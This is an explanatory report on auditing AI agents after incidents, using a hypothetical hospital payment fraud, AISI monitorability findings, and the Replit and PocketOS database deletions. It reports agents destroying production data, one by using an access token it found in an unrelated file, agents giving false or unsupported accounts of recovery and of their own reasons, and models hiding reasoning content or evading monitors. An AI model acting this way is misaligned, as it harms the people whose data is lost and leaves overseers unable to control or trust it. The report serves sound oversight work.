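The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because a trace could accurately describe how the agent checked the invoice number and the amount, yet leave out that the email came from an unfamiliar address.

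In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AISI's pre-release tests of leading models. They found that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts the ability to understand an incident afterward as part of oversight, so the findings matter to auditors as well as to people watching agents live.

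The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the results of a test of how hard a problem a model can solve without writing down its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

A clerk needs only a few minutes to decide whether to accept new bank details. The test covered mathematics, so it doesn't establish that a model could make that decision without writing anything down. But if the ability carries over to such decisions, the hospital's trace might contain the decision and none of the reasoning.

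AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. In a separate simulation, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that checked only their actions.

The hospital should still keep reasoning traces, because a trace that contains a mistaken belief gives it something specific to test. But a trace with nothing suspicious in it doesn't prove that nothing went wrong.

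#### When the provider keeps the reasoning

The hospital may not receive the full reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, reports that users of OpenAI's o3 model tended to see only a "sanitized summary". If the provider returns only a summary, the hospital's harness cannot store the full reasoning.

A summary may leave out an important detail. "I checked the supplier's request and updated the record" could fairly summarize a trace in which the agent noticed the unfamiliar address and carried on, or one in which it never noticed the address. The hospital would respond differently to these two traces, as in the EchoLeak case.

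The hospital's log should therefore label each piece of reasoning as full text, a summary or absent. Otherwise an auditor on day 75 might mistake a gap in the summary for a gap in the reasoning. If the provider stores the full text, the hospital's contract should specify how to request it, and the hospital has to do so before the provider's retention period ends. If the provider won't release it, the hospital will depend more on the saved inputs and reruns.

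### Explanations after the fact

When someone asks an agent why it acted, the model generates an answer from the text in its input, including the question. It has no separate memory of the earlier computation. If the hospital asks in the original session, the input may still contain the email and the tool calls, so the answer can at least be consistent with them. If the hospital opens a new session on day 75 and supplies only the payment record, the answer can only be a guess.

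#### Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes. Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. In posts from the time, which LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible and that all versions of the database were gone. He then reported that "the rollback did work".

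Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but also reports that the agent's answer was wrong. Lemkin thought the agent either had made up the answer or didn't know what recovery options it had. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. According to NDTV, he also wrote that Replit had backups and could restore a project with one click. He promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened.

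A customer who believed the agent's claim about the rollback might have stopped trying to recover the data. Lemkin could test that claim by trying the rollback, but he could not easily test the agent's account of its reasons. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked to rate the damage, gave itself 95 out of 100. No log could confirm that the agent had panicked, and the 95 was not based on any measurement.

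#### PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

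Crane asked the agent why it had acted as it did. The reply listed rules that the agent had broken and ended with "I violated every principle I was given". Crane calls this a confession and presents it as "the agent on the record, in writing". An auditor would have to check each of the reply's claims separately.

| Claim in the reply | Record that could test it |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked for the deletion | The user's prompts |
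| The agent hadn't read Railway's documentation | The trace of its tool calls |
| A rule forbade the deletion | The system prompt and the project's rules |
| The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | At best, reasoning from before the command |

The third claim is doubtful. The rule quoted in the reply bans destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user requests them. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, so it didn't break that rule as worded. In its reply, the agent applied the rule anyway, arguing that deleting a database is worse than the commands the rule mentions. The hospital could make a similar mistake if an agent admitted breaking the payment policy and the hospital accepted the admission without reading the policy.

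Only the fourth claim would explain the incident, and Crane's post includes no reasoning from before the command to support it. The Daily WTF exaggerates when it objects that a model will confess to anything if asked in the right way, but the hospital could test its own agent for this problem. It could give the model the log of a run in which a clerk changed the bank details and ask why it made the change. If the model apologizes for what the clerk did, an apology for its own action is poor evidence of why it acted.

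Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, was published four days after the incident and confirms the command and the token's broad access. It corrects what Crane had written about 30 hours after the deletion, that the backups were gone and the newest one he could use was three months old. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, but Railway had backups elsewhere and recovered the database. Crane later confirmed the recovery, according to Information Age.

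Crane also believed that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but Railway hadn't made the choice clear. Railway could establish all this from its own systems without asking the agent, but its records can't show why the agent chose to delete the volume.

### Rerunning the case

To rerun the payment with one thing changed, the hospital needs its saved snapshots of the original inputs and simulated versions of the supplier database and payment platform, so that no test moves real money.

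Reruns can differ from the original, and from one another, for several reasons:

- Sampling. A model computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and software draws one at random. One different word early on can lead to a different action. Reusing the random seed and other settings reduces this variation, but small rounding differences between machines can still change the output.
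- Updates. The provider may change the model behind a name, and the hospital may have changed its harness or tools since the payment.
- Retired versions. Tests on a successor model can show whether the risk remains, but not what caused the loss. Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators secure access to the original system when an incident is serious enough.
- Different surroundings. The agent may take a step that it didn't take in the original run, such as looking up a telephone number, for which the hospital has no saved reply.
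- Signs of a test. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, 凤凰网 reports. The simulated systems should therefore look like the real ones.

For a comparison, the hospital should use a different seed for each run, because 20 runs with the same seed could all produce nearly the same result.

#### How many repetitions

The obvious first test is to remove the whole email. The agent would then almost certainly not enter a new account number, because the thief's number appears nowhere else. That result would confirm that the email was necessary for the loss, but it wouldn't show what in the email persuaded the agent.

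Removing only the sentence about the telephone call is more informative. Suppose the agent changes the bank details in 12 of 20 runs with the sentence and 8 of 20 without it. This is weak evidence that the sentence matters, because a gap at least this wide would occur more than one time in four if the true rate were 50% with or without it.

The number of runs needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. The table shows how many runs give an 80% chance of detecting an effect, using a test that would wrongly report one about 5% of the time when there is none.

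| Changes with the sentence | Changes without it | Runs needed of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 23 |
| 60% | 40% | 97 |
| 60% | 50% | 388 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. A test with 20 runs of each version can therefore find a major cause but will often miss a modest one. If the hospital tests many sentences, it also needs a stricter threshold, since at a 5% threshold about one in 20 sentences that have no effect will look like a cause.

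### Whether an audit needs reasons

Some specialists think accountability doesn't depend on an agent's reasons. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that the first questions in a dispute are who authorized the action, within what limits, and what happened. On this view, an agent's explanation matters very little. For example, the supplier is still owed $48,200 whether the agent misread the email or never noticed the sender's address.

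Neely's preferred safeguard is a limit outside the model. He describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could process refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and the system stopped a $40 one regardless of the model's reasoning. The hospital's payment platform could likewise refuse any new account that a staff member hasn't confirmed. Neely accepts that a chat log is enough for an agent that only drafts summaries or books meetings.

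He finds support in Australia. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that a parliamentary committee on AI published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, on November 24, 2026. Neely paraphrases Recommendation 22 as saying that when agents carry out tasks for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible, the law must be able to hold that person or company accountable. This paraphrase covers who must answer for an agent, but not what evidence of the agent's reasons anyone must keep.

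The opposing view is that people can't prevent a second failure without knowing the cause of the first. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could see the behavior, but the cause wasn't obvious even to its staff. The company suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. A record of who approved the update would not have shown which changes to reverse.

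O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI undermines accountability when people can't monitor it. Reasons matter in criminal law, which generally requires a culpable state of mind as well as a wrongful act, as Just Security explains. In the hospital's case, the relevant state of mind would be that of a person, such as a manager who knew that the agent skipped telephone checks and left it running. Emails and earlier incident reports would be better evidence of that person's state of mind than anything the agent wrote.

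Neely's approach is enough to decide who owes the supplier its money, and an outside limit can block a known kind of bad payment. But the hospital also needs a cause it can test to choose between repairing the email screening, the system prompt and the model. That cause doesn't have to be a reason in the human sense.

Civil claims can also depend on what caused the loss, because a claimant usually has to show that the other side's failure probably led to it. Suppose the harness vendor had promised to put a warning on emails from unfamiliar senders, but the warning was missing. In reruns, the agent changes the bank details 60% of the time without the warning and 40% with it. If the warning never makes the agent less careful, it would have prevented 20 of every 60 bad changes, or one in three. That is too few to show that the missing warning probably caused this loss. If the rate with the warning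 were 20%, the warning would have prevented two in three, and the hospital would have a much stronger claim.
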